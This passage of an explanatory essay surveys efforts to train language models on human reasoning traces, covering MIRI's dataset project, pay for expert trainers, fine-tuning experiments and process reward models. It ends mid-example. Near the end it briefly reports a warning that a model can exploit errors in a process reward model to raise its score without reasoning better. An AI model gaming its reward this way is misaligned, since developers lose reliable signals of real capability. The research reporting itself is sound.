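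Two recent graduates spent part of the summer of 2022 looking into a company that would supply human data to safety researchers. They considered the bounty and turned it down. They had doubts about the length, although MIRI told them that authors who wrote good steps tended not to mind writing many. They were more worried that the plans for using the dataset were vague, and that payment depended on one person's judgement.

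MIRI later made it easier for writers to start. An applicant could earn $100 for six to eight trial steps and an outline, then $50 for five more steps with detailed feedback, before getting a contract at $10 a step. MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024.

MIRI (2024) said it had hoped for a new kind of dataset and for a leader who could build an organisation to produce it and perhaps run other projects. "Neither hope played out," it wrote, and "the ML field has moved on", so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later. MIRI thanked the many writers who had contributed but did not say how much they had finished.

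MIRI did not say which developments it had in mind. One was probably a Google paper, published two months after the announcement, which showed that a large language model will write out intermediate steps if its prompt includes a few examples of such steps. Anyone who only wanted visible reasoning from a model could then get it at almost no cost. That reasoning may not resemble a person's, so commissioned traces are still useful where the resemblance matters.

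### Whether the thoughts do any work

A commenter saw an important difference between MIRI's plan and Ought's. In Ought's system, each step uses the output of the one before, so a bad search query leads to bad passages. In MIRI's plan, a model might predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms. The thoughts would then look like a dungeon master's reasoning without revealing anything about how the model wrote the story.

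Another commenter replied that a thought must be written before a passage to influence it, since one written afterwards can only rationalise it. MIRI did put most of the thoughts first. Let h be the story so far. One mode of the model would learn to predict the thoughts from h, and a second would learn to predict the next passage from h and the thoughts. This training minimises the process loss, with h in place of the question. It allows the thoughts to influence the passage, but if h already makes the next passage easy to predict, the second mode can do well without using the thoughts.

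One way to find out is to edit the thoughts. If someone changes Morven from a fire mage to a water mage, Lior should start worrying about a flood. If he still worries about fire, the model isn't using that thought. MIRI wanted this kind of edit to change the story in a controllable way. A developer could also hide h from the second mode, so that it had to write from the thoughts alone. The thoughts would then have to repeat everything needed for the next passage, which no human author does in her head.

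The same doubt applies to the human authors, who could write a passage first and make up the thoughts afterwards. One person who tried this found it much harder than writing down real thoughts and then the passage they led to, so authors may have little reason to cheat. The pair who wrote MIRI's sample run guarded against the problem by taking turns, so that the person who wrote the thoughts never wrote the passage that followed. Whenever the thoughts left out something important, the other writer noticed immediately.

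Taking turns ensures that the thoughts contain enough information, but it makes them instructions for a colleague. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, writing such instructions is explaining rather than thinking aloud. The method would suit Ought, since each step makes sense to someone who must act on it, but it weakens the case for treating the result as a record of how one author thinks.

Another suggestion was to test whether the traces were faithful. The organisers would hide the thoughts in a finished run, pay a second team to invent replacements, and reward that team if evaluators mistook the replacements for the originals. If the evaluators couldn't tell the difference, MIRI's reviewers presumably couldn't tell which submissions recorded real thinking either.

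Filling in thoughts at every step may also misrepresent when people think hardest. A commenter noted that human game masters plan a lot in advance, handle many exchanges automatically and think hard at a few critical moments. He suggested recording them as they think aloud, then condensing the transcript if necessary. People who voice whatever comes to mind produce about 7,300 words an hour. Assuming 160 working hours a month, an author at MIRI's expected pace would write about 940 words an hour. Speech would therefore be much cheaper per word, but it would be more repetitive, and the author couldn't easily write the story while talking.

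### An inner monologue for the next word

A later proposal would apply the idea to any text. It came up in a discussion of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. People would read a passage, try to predict the next word, and write down their inner monologue as they did so. One model would learn to predict the monologue from the passage. A second would learn to predict the next word from the passage and the monologue. The developer would combine them only after training.

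Someone reading a detective novel who reaches "the murderer was" might write that the gardener had no alibi, but that the author has been hinting at the doctor. The passage is x, the next word is y, and the monologue is the missing z. Ordinary text already provides x and y in enormous quantities. The developer can also measure how informative a monologue is by checking how much it raises the probability the second model assigns to the correct word.

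Training the models separately is meant to keep the monologue human. The first model isn't rewarded for finding the right word, so training doesn't push it toward a private shorthand that helps the second model but people can't follow. The proposer also imagined an interface where a user could point at a word and see what the model was "thinking" when choosing it.

Many words need no thought, so the proposer would collect monologues only for the tricky ones. If one word in 20 is tricky and each monologue takes 40 words, a 1,000-word article would need 2,000 words of monologue, which would cost about $67 at 3.3 cents a word. That is affordable for thousands of articles but not for a pretraining corpus.

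A more basic problem is that the reader is guessing what someone else wrote. Her monologue about the detective novel is real reasoning, but it shows how a reader interprets clues rather than how the novelist decided to plant them. A model trained this way on published proofs might learn how a mathematician follows a proof without learning how anyone found it.

### What AI companies pay experts to write

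Spending on training data produced by experts now far exceeds MIRI's budget. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor, a recruiting company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025. Dermatologists could earn up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report that draws on Mercor's figures and on interviews in *Fast Company*, reports that the network had grown to over 100,000 people by 2026. Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour and a total of over $4 million a day. Its chief executive says AI companies want three to four times as many experts as it can supply.

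Pay rates vary widely. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to pay data cited by Dagens PS. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares companies by the median rate each advertised on 4 December 2026 for work open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, the highest median was $300 an hour, at Surge AI, and the lowest was $24.

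The table gives the estimated cost of written thoughts at these rates, assuming experts write as fast as MIRI expected its authors to. Experts would probably write more slowly on hard problems, so each word would cost more.

| Rate | Per hour | Per word | 30 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, $10 a step | $31 | 3.3 cents | $1.0 million |
| MIRI, $20 a step | $63 | 6.7 cents | $2.0 million |
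| Mercor's average | $111 | 11.8 cents | $3.6 million |
| Highest advertised rate for attorneys | $400 | 42.7 cents | $12.8 million |

Mercor pays out enough each day to buy about 36,000 hours of work at its average rate. MIRI's 100 runs would have taken about 32,000 hours, so money is no longer the main obstacle to a dataset of that size.

Most of this money, however, seems to buy ideal answers and criteria for judging them rather than records of people's thoughts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese feature, describes several hundred people working on one Mercor project. They invented questions a chatbot user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. According to the feature, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria for work that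 a computer can't check.

An ideal answer is y, and the criteria are for checking y. A lawyer's criteria might require a memo to identify the right statute and mention the filing deadline. They show some of what she values, but not how she found the statute or which theory of the case she tried first. She did that thinking during paid hours, but the project didn't keep it.

Besides hourly pay, these projects also take a lot of staff effort. A member of OpenAI's WebGPT team told the two graduates that about 60% of the team's effort had gone into collecting data. Another researcher said that explaining an idea reliably to contractors was often more work than doing the task oneself. On the project that 凤凰网 describes, nobody told the writers whose model they were training or why, and managers cancelled the work within days of one writer's arrival. Writers who don't know the purpose of their work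 can hardly judge which of their thoughts are worth recording. Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly because, as Mint reports, it has caught contractors using AI to do the work.

Experts are often paid to find problems that the latest models can't solve, and this is getting harder. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, told *Fast Company* that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Training AI to imitate how people think doesn't require such hard problems. A lawyer's notes on a routine case would show how she thinks even if a model could already reach the same conclusion, and routine cases take her less time.

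## Training models on human-written reasoning

In 2025, two groups of researchers each compared language models fine-tuned on human-written solutions with the same models fine-tuned on generated traces. The models trained on generated traces usually gave more correct answers. Both groups scored only the answers, so their results are better evidence about how capable a model becomes from training on human reasoning than about whether it reasons like a person.

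### Fifty problems, written up four times

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked how few examples it takes to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, which writes a long trace with checks and changes of approach before it answers. The Nvidia-led team started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been fine-tuned. They would count the attempt as a success if the fine-tuned model clearly beat a model more than twice its size that doesn't write long traces.

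The test had 256 problems from American mathematics competitions in 2024 and 2025, each with a single number as its answer. Each model tried every problem 64 times. One score is the share of all attempts that were right. The other, the majority-vote score, is the share of problems for which the most common of the 64 answers was right.

For training, the team picked 50 other problems at random from the Art of Problem Solving forums. One is to find all whole-number solutions of x² + 2y² = z². The volunteers who wrote the solutions were former mathematics competitors, now students, professors and engineers. The solutions then went through four versions.

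In the first version, the volunteers described their thinking in as much detail as they could. The team told them not to copy the style of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Their solutions often explained more than a textbook would.

The second version split each solution into labelled phases to make the exploration explicit. The phases were restating the problem, trying a straightforward approach, meeting an obstacle under the heading "But wait...", trying another approach and giving the answer.

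The third added special cases right after the restatement. This came from a teaching technique that Du and colleagues call "going back to the first grade", in which students first solve a much simpler version of a problem or guess an easy case. For x² + 2y² = z², for instance, a solver might try y = 2 and notice that x = 1 and z = 3 work, since 1 + 8 = 9.

In the fourth version, the team rearranged the steps into an order in which someone might have discovered them. People who write up a solution after finding it tend to give the conclusion first and then support it, whereas a reasoning model might find that angle A equals angle B, then that B equals C, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

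For comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated 512 solutions to each of the same 50 problems. The team kept one correct solution per problem, roughly matching the human solutions in length. They also had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that doesn't produce long reasoning traces, write thousands of solutions and edit the volunteers' fourth version.

| Training data | Solutions | Average tokens | Attempts right | Majority vote right |
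|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model following instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that also saw examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, best of five sets | 4,953 | 1,345 | 12.4% | 15.8% |
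| QwQ | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| None (the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct) | – | – | 11.7% | 16.1% |

None of the three revisions beat the first version, although the differences are small and could be chance. The first version is also the best record of thinking. The problems had already been solved when the revisions were written, so a "But wait..." in a revision may mark an obstacle the volunteer really met or one added for the reader. The revisions made the text look more like a reasoning model's output, which is a different aim from recording the volunteers' thinking more accurately.

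The model trained on version 1 got only 5.5% of its attempts right, but its majority vote was nearly as accurate as the larger model's. Its wrong answers must have been scattered enough that the right answer, though fairly rare, could still be the most common one. Perhaps the model had learned to state a key step confidently, as people do in write-ups, but not how to find one, so it tried a different step each time. Du and colleagues did not test this explanation.

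### Why the human solutions did worse

To find out what made QwQ's traces effective, Du and colleagues changed one property at a time and retrained the model. Fifty traces that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as fifty that ended in a right one (21.2% against 19.3%). Removing the ten most common phrases like "but wait" made little difference (18.7%). Traces for problems that QwQ usually solved gave 21.2%, compared with 19.4% for problems it usually failed. Five traces for each of ten problems did as well as one for each of fifty.

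Longer traces helped slightly. Sets averaging about 2,400 tokens gave 19.7%, and sets averaging about 6,000 gave 23.3%. But length can't explain the gap, because the human solutions were longer than the traces in the shortest of these sets and still did far worse. Phrases like "But wait..." can't explain it either, since adding them to the human solutions did not help and removing them from QwQ's traces did not hurt.

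Du and colleagues suspect that the structure of QwQ's traces matters most, but they didn't test this by removing that structure. One of their two hypotheses about the human solutions is that the volunteers reconstructed their reasoning after solving the problem informally, which hid how they had found the solution. Medawar made the same complaint about scientific papers. The fourth version tried to fix the order of the steps but did almost no better than the third. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because rearranging the steps of a finished solution can't restore attempts that nobody wrote down.

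The other hypothesis is that several people wrote the solutions in different styles, which gave the model less of a pattern to learn from. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct edited the solutions, it made them more uniform, and accuracy rose to between 7.8% and 10.0%. But the editing also shortened them, by more than half in one case, and put them partly in the words of a closely related model. Any of these changes could have raised accuracy. A better test would be to have one volunteer write all 50 solutions.

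The training settings may also account for some of the gap. The team chose them by trying several combinations on QwQ's traces, then used the best combination throughout. One setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. The model trained on QwQ's traces got only 6.5% with a rate ten times higher and 8.5% with one ten times lower, so the wrong rate can lower the score from the best data in the study almost to that from the human solutions. Du and colleagues don't report looking for the rate that suits the human solutions best.

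The success with QwQ's traces depended partly on the base model. Training on only 20 of them raised its accuracy to 17.1%, and 20 examples can't teach much mathematics. More likely, they prompted the model to use an ability it already had from earlier training. The same traces brought little improvement in smaller versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The experiment therefore compares how well human and generated traces elicit reasoning the model can already do. If the volunteers' way of working was less familiar to the model, 50 examples may have been too few to teach it.

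Du and colleagues remain optimistic that carefully curated human traces could work, even in small numbers, and they have published all four versions. A much larger trial would also be affordable. Solutions to 7,500 problems, at the length of version 4, would total about 18 million words and cost about $2.1 million at Mercor's average pay and the writing speed that MIRI expected.

### Wrong answers from a model against right answers from people

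Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, used existing collections with many more solutions. They took all 7,500 human solutions in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had a larger model, Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, write 64 solutions to each problem. They built one set from the model's solutions that reached the right answer and another from those that reached a wrong one. They fine-tuned small models on each set separately, and did the same with 594 school word problems from GSM8K and 354 short programming tasks from MBPP.

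| Test | Model | Human solutions | Generated, right answer | Generated, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 34% | 32% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% | 52% | 53% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 70% | 69% |
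| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 47% | 45% |

Each figure is the model's best score at any point in training, so all of them are slightly inflated. On MATH and GSM8K, Qwen scored about as well after training on human solutions as on generated ones, probably because the base model could already solve most of the problems. Gemma and Llama scored lower after training on correct human solutions than on generated solutions with wrong answers.

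Llama's lead on MATH is less secure than it appears in the table. Its best score was 23%, both with Gemma's wrong solutions and with correct solutions it had written itself. But its average score was 15% with Gemma's wrong solutions and 17% with the human ones.

The result for Gemma-2-2B on MATH is much firmer. Chandra and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds, and the model averaged 16.2% when trained on human solutions, 18.3% on wrong generated ones and 22.3% on right generated ones. Each average is uncertain by at most one percentage point. They also tried six combinations of learning rate and batch size, and human solutions gave the lowest score in all six. This resolves, for this model, the doubt about training settings that remains for the Nvidia experiment.

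Training on thousands of human solutions did not improve the MATH scores of Gemma-2-2B or Llama. Gemma scored 17% and Llama 19% after training, the same as they had scored without fine-tuning when given four worked examples in the prompt.

Wrong solutions may help because their reasoning is often mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's wrong solutions and found that six had only minor problems, such as an arithmetic slip at the end. Of ten solutions they read that reached the right answer, four rested on bad reasoning. In one of those four, the task was to count the possible four-course programmes that include English and at least one of algebra and geometry. Gemma counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times, under different descriptions, and added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. The right answer is 9 because there are three programmes with both courses, three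 with only algebra and three with only geometry.

This example also shows a weakness in the test scores, since a model that reasoned this way would get full marks. These comparisons mostly use finished work as their examples of human reasoning. MATH and GSM8K contain tidy worked solutions, and the prompt for MBPP asks for code without comments or explanations. The experiments show that models learn less from polished human solutions than from generated ones, but they didn't test any record of a person thinking a problem through.

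### Closeness to the model's own writing

Chandra and colleagues think that generated solutions work better partly because they resemble what the model would write anyway. Part of their evidence is the loss at the start of training, which for Gemma-2-2B on MATH was 0.86 per token on human solutions and between 0.55 and 0.59 on generated ones. This means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 42% (e^−0.86) in a human solution and about 57% in a generated one. Llama also started with a lower loss on Gemma's solutions than on human ones, even though different companies trained the two models.

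A low starting loss can have two causes, however. For text from any source, the average loss is the sum of two parts:

average loss = H + D

H is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the source is itself unpredictable. D is the extra loss from differences between the model's probabilities and the source's. Suppose that half of all human solutions begin with "Let" and half with "We". A model that assigns each word a probability of 50% has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on the first word, all of it H. A model that assigns 90% to "Let" and 10% to "We" has an average loss of 1.20, so D is 0.51.

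Only D measures distance from the model's own writing. Human solutions could have a high loss because many people wrote them in many ways, which raises H. The generated solutions came from one model set to favour likely tokens, which lowers H. Du and colleagues suspect mixed styles, which would mainly affect H, while Chandra and colleagues propose closeness to the model's own writing, which D measures. The starting loss can't distinguish between these explanations.

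Paraphrasing gives more direct evidence. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT rewrite the human solutions to MATH in its own words, following the same logical steps. Training on the rewritten solutions raised the best score of Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20%. The best score of Gemma-2-9B rose from 30% to 37%, higher than with any of the generated solutions. Rewriting the human programs in MBPP helped all three models tested on it, and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 28% to 46%. The rewrites were supposed to keep the same steps, so the original wording must have held the models back.

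But rewriting the MATH solutions hardly brought them closer to the model, at least by the measure in *Shape of Thought*. It reduced the loss by only about 0.03 per token, roughly a tenth of the gap in starting loss between human and generated solutions. This comparison is rough because the two losses come from separate measurements, but such a small change seems unlikely to explain a seven-point gain. In the printed example, the rewritten solution ends with "Final Answer" and the result, in the format the test requires, while the human solution does not. The rewrite also adds a few connecting phrases, such as telling the reader to imagine a circle. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the expected format or from clearer explanations.

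Closeness alone is not enough. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma write solutions that were wrong at every step. One multiplied the number of lemons per gallon of lemonade by the square root of 24 for no reason. These solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, about as low as the sound ones, but training on them brought Gemma-2-2B down to 8% on MATH, below the 12% it scored with no training and no examples. When a quarter of the solutions were nonsense and the rest had right answers, it scored 18%. In Countdown, a number game with a varying target, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% after training on generated solutions with right answers and 16% after training on ones with wrong answers.

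This account also fits part of the Nvidia result. Training on thousands of short, shallow solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave about 12%, more than double the result from human solutions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is closely related to the model being trained, which may have helped, as may the much larger number of solutions. But QwQ belongs to the same family, and training on 50 of its traces gave 19.3%. Something else must explain that further gain, most likely that QwQ's traces contained a real search for the answer. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was instructed to sound like someone thinking aloud, with phrases such as "Hmm, let me see...", its solutions did no better than the larger model's baseline.

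Models that already write long traces may be even more sensitive. *Weasel* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks on websites, reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on traces from another model or an annotation process can make it worse. It avoids this by keeping the recorded actions but discarding the original reasoning and having the model write its own reasons for the actions.

When the goal is to imitate how people think, human reasoning traces are useful because they differ from what the model would write itself. Selecting only the traces it finds easy to predict would favour its existing habits and leave out the most distinctively human examples. Paraphrasing is a more promising compromise, since it could keep a person's steps while changing the wording. Developers would have to check that the steps are preserved, because a model asked for a clear solution may well remove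 hesitations and failed attempts.

Neither group measured how closely the models' reasoning resembled human thought. One way to do so would be to hold back some human solutions and check whether training makes their steps more probable, as the process loss requires. Another would be to look for human-like failures, as with the division puzzles in the Game of 24. A model could improve on both measures while its accuracy stayed the same or fell. The evidence is also limited to mathematics and code, and to base models released in 2024, nearly all of them small. We can infer little from it about a large model trained on the reasoning of lawyers or doctors.

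### Why OpenAI and DeepSeek chose reinforcement learning

The two laboratories that did most to make reasoning models popular have publicly explained why they did not rely on human traces. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), an online talk about the reasoning model o1, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled that asking GPT-3 to think step by step had improved its answers as early as 2021. But he said the method wasn't robust, and GPT-3 could not sustain its reasoning for long. It had not been trained on records of the thought process, which he said are hard to find because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to have the model develop its own way of reasoning.

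By this account, OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the record did not exist. Parascandolo did not claim that human traces would have worked badly. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1 three weeks earlier, the training taught the model to recognise its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when one wasn't working. On the 2024 exams of the AIME, an American competition for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%.

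Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that human reasoning traces are slow to scale up and introduce cognitive biases. They also argue that a model trained to copy human thinking can't do better than its examples and won't explore better ways of reasoning that people don't use. They therefore skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained a first version of R1, called R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a simple format. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

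The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* adds that human responses often leave out reflection and verification. That is true of finished answers, but not of good think-aloud protocols. The supplement also acknowledges that the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, which included a great deal of mathematics and code and therefore many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Because of this pretraining, the model could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

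The claim that human examples cap performance is plausible for a model that learns only by imitation. But Conjecture wanted such a cap, and it hoped to preserve familiar mistakes, which are some of the biases DeepSeek wanted to avoid. The two organisations could agree on how human traces affect a model and still disagree about whether to use them.

DeepSeek's own results complicate the case against human-like reasoning. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so Guo and colleagues started again from the base model, first training it on a few thousand examples in a conversational style closer to human thinking. After this stage, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME. This was far above R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% but well below the 77.9% R1-Zero reached, a shortfall Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then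 raised the new model's score to 74.0%. After further training, the finished R1 scored 79.8%, slightly more than R1-Zero, but it still scored lower on China's national mathematics olympiad, with 78.8% against 88.1%.

A readable, conversational style is therefore compatible with strong results. This doesn't show that human traces would have worked equally well, because DeepSeek used language models to write at least some of the examples. Like Gemma's paraphrases of human solutions, those examples sounded like human thinking but didn't record it.

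In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, Hunter Lightman of OpenAI described the same difference between sounding human and solving problems as people do. He had waited a long time to see a language model backtrack. During the work on o1, he finally read traces he could follow in which the model got stuck, wrote that something was wrong and took a step back. Yet when o1 attempted problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students, Lightman saw that it didn't approach them quite as a person would. It earned half the marks on one problem that had defeated most contestants but could barely start another that they had found easy.

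## Having people judge each step

Judging whether a step is right usually takes less effort than writing one. Process supervision, the approach Ought favoured, takes advantage of this by having a language model write the solutions while people only mark the steps. The marks are used to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score the steps of new solutions without further human help.

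### From marked steps to a score

The developer first has a model write many solutions to each problem. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ. They are easy to split into steps if the model has learned to put each step on its own line. People then label each step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's labelers mark each step of a solution as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. Any other step was negative.

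One of the problems asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the whole numbers from 1 to 20 multiplied together). The model began by restating what it had to find, and the labeler marked this neutral. Two steps later it wrote that 200,000 is 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000, and the labeler marked the step negative.

The process reward model is usually a language model too. Fine-tuning teaches it to predict the label after each step, so on a new solution it can give a probability, pᵢ, that step i is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these to get the probability that every step is correct:

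score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The table applies the formula to three attempts at the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 7, 8, 8. The probabilities, in brackets, are invented.

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7 − 8/8) × 4 | 8/8 = 1 (0.98) | 7 − 1 = 6 (0.98) | 6 × 4 = 24 (0.99) | 0.95 |
| 7 × 8 − 8 × 4 | 8 × 4 = 32 (0.97) | 7 × 8 = 56 (0.90) | 56 − 32 = 24 (0.99) | 0.86 |
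| 8 × 4 − 8 | 8 × 4 = 32 (0.97) | 32 − 8 = 24 (0.40) | "that's 24, so done" (0.05) | 0.02 |

The developer can keep the highest-scoring attempt, which leaves the model that wrote the attempts unchanged, or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Multiplying the probabilities puts long solutions at a disadvantage. A solution with three steps at 0.98 each scores 0.94, but one with twenty scores 0.67. A trace with checks and changes of approach has more steps than a tidy one, so it can score lower even if the reward model gives every step in both the same probability.

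### What the early experiments found

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using the school word problems in GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, as well as trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which the solution contained at least one wrong step. For example, a model working out how many face masks someone uses every two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right answer, 12.

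The first comparison used no reward models. A model fine-tuned on GSM8K's human solutions got 22.3% of the answers wrong. A model trained only on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer did about as well, at 23.5%. But its trace error, the share of solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the first model.

To train a process reward model, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. The researchers counted every step before it as correct, and that step and every later one as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. They also trained an outcome reward model, which learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right. The model fine-tuned on human solutions then wrote 96 solutions to each test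 problem, and each reward model helped choose among them.

| How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The human step labels added little. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer-based labels it was trained on. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

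The trace error rate depends heavily on who judges the steps, since people evidently disagree about which steps to accept even in school arithmetic. The 3.5% in the table is an average over raters. The rate was 0.5% when both raters had to call a step wrong, and 6.5% when one was enough.

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4 before fine-tuning for chat, and the harder competition problems in MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because the reward model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

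The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. The outcome reward model did so for 72.4%, and taking the most common answer gave the right result for 69.6%. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Training on step labels again gave better results. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the original process reward model scored 72.9% and the outcome reward model 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between the two methods because they had few step labels.

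The greatest-common-factor problem gives a rough idea of the cost. Its labeler spent 4 minutes 38 seconds on seven labels, or about 40 seconds each. If that pace was typical, 800,000 labels took about 8,800 hours. At $31 an hour, the average AI trainer's wage, that would cost about $270,000, or under $4 a solution. At the same wage and the writing speed MIRI expected, writing a solution as long as the Nvidia volunteers' fourth version would cost about $80. This estimate rests on one timing and omits staff and quality control, but judging is clearly much cheaper than writing.

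### Labels without people

Developers soon looked for ways to avoid paying labelers at all. *PRO-Step* (2026) names Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, two methods from 2024 that label steps automatically. The basic idea is to stop a solution after step i, have a model finish it N times from there, and count how many of the continuations reach the known answer:

label for step i = (continuations that reach the right answer) / N

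Suppose that a model continues eight times from 8/8 = 1 and finds (7 − 1) × 4 in seven of those tries. The label is 7/8, or 0.88. From 8 × 4 = 32, it finds 7 × 8 − 32 in only two of eight tries, so the label is 0.25. Both steps are correct and can lead to 24, but their labels differ because the model is better at finishing from the first. A false step can also get a good label, because the model may recover from it or make a second error that cancels it.

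In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team compared labels from continuations with human labels and with labels from a language model asked to judge each step. Labels from continuations measure a step's chance of leading to the right answer, which is a poor substitute for its correctness. Reward models trained on them generally did worse, both at verifying steps and on new kinds of problem.

ProcessBench, a test from the same company, measures whether a judge can find mistakes. As *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) explains, the judge reads a solution and must name the first wrong step, if there is one. It can fail by accepting a faulty solution, rejecting a sound one or naming the wrong step. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), the ProcessBench study found that existing process reward models typically broke down on problems harder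 than those in GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary language models prompted to criticise the solution step by step did better.

Many newer judges, like those critics, write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Researchers have also extended step-level judging to medicine, science and, in *BioPRM* (2026), laboratory protocols. But *PRO-Step* describes the field as still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is right. When an AI agent carries out a task on a computer, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers then have to estimate the action's value from how the task turns out, which brings back much of outcome supervision.

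Using a learned judge as the main reward is also risky. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit systematic errors in a process reward model, raising its score without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the judge with checks that a program can run, and other researchers train step-level judges on labels from formal verification tools. Both approaches are promising for getting correct steps, but they use even less information about people.

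### Accepting a step and producing one

Step labels record which steps people accept, but not which step a person would have taken, what she noticed or why she chose it. Labels generated automatically from continuations do not even record whether a person accepts the step.

In the Game of 24 with 4, 7, 8 and 8, at least six first steps can still lead to 24: 8/8, 8 × 4, 7 × 8, 8 − 4, 8 − 7 and 4 + 7. A careful labeler would accept all six, so the labels would not show the preference for addition over division that Wurgaft and colleagues found.

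A labeler may also accept a step that nobody would think of. Suppose that a model faces the MATH problem of minimising (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a > b > 0 and ab = 8, and begins by writing

a² + b² − 8(a − b) = (a − b − 4)²

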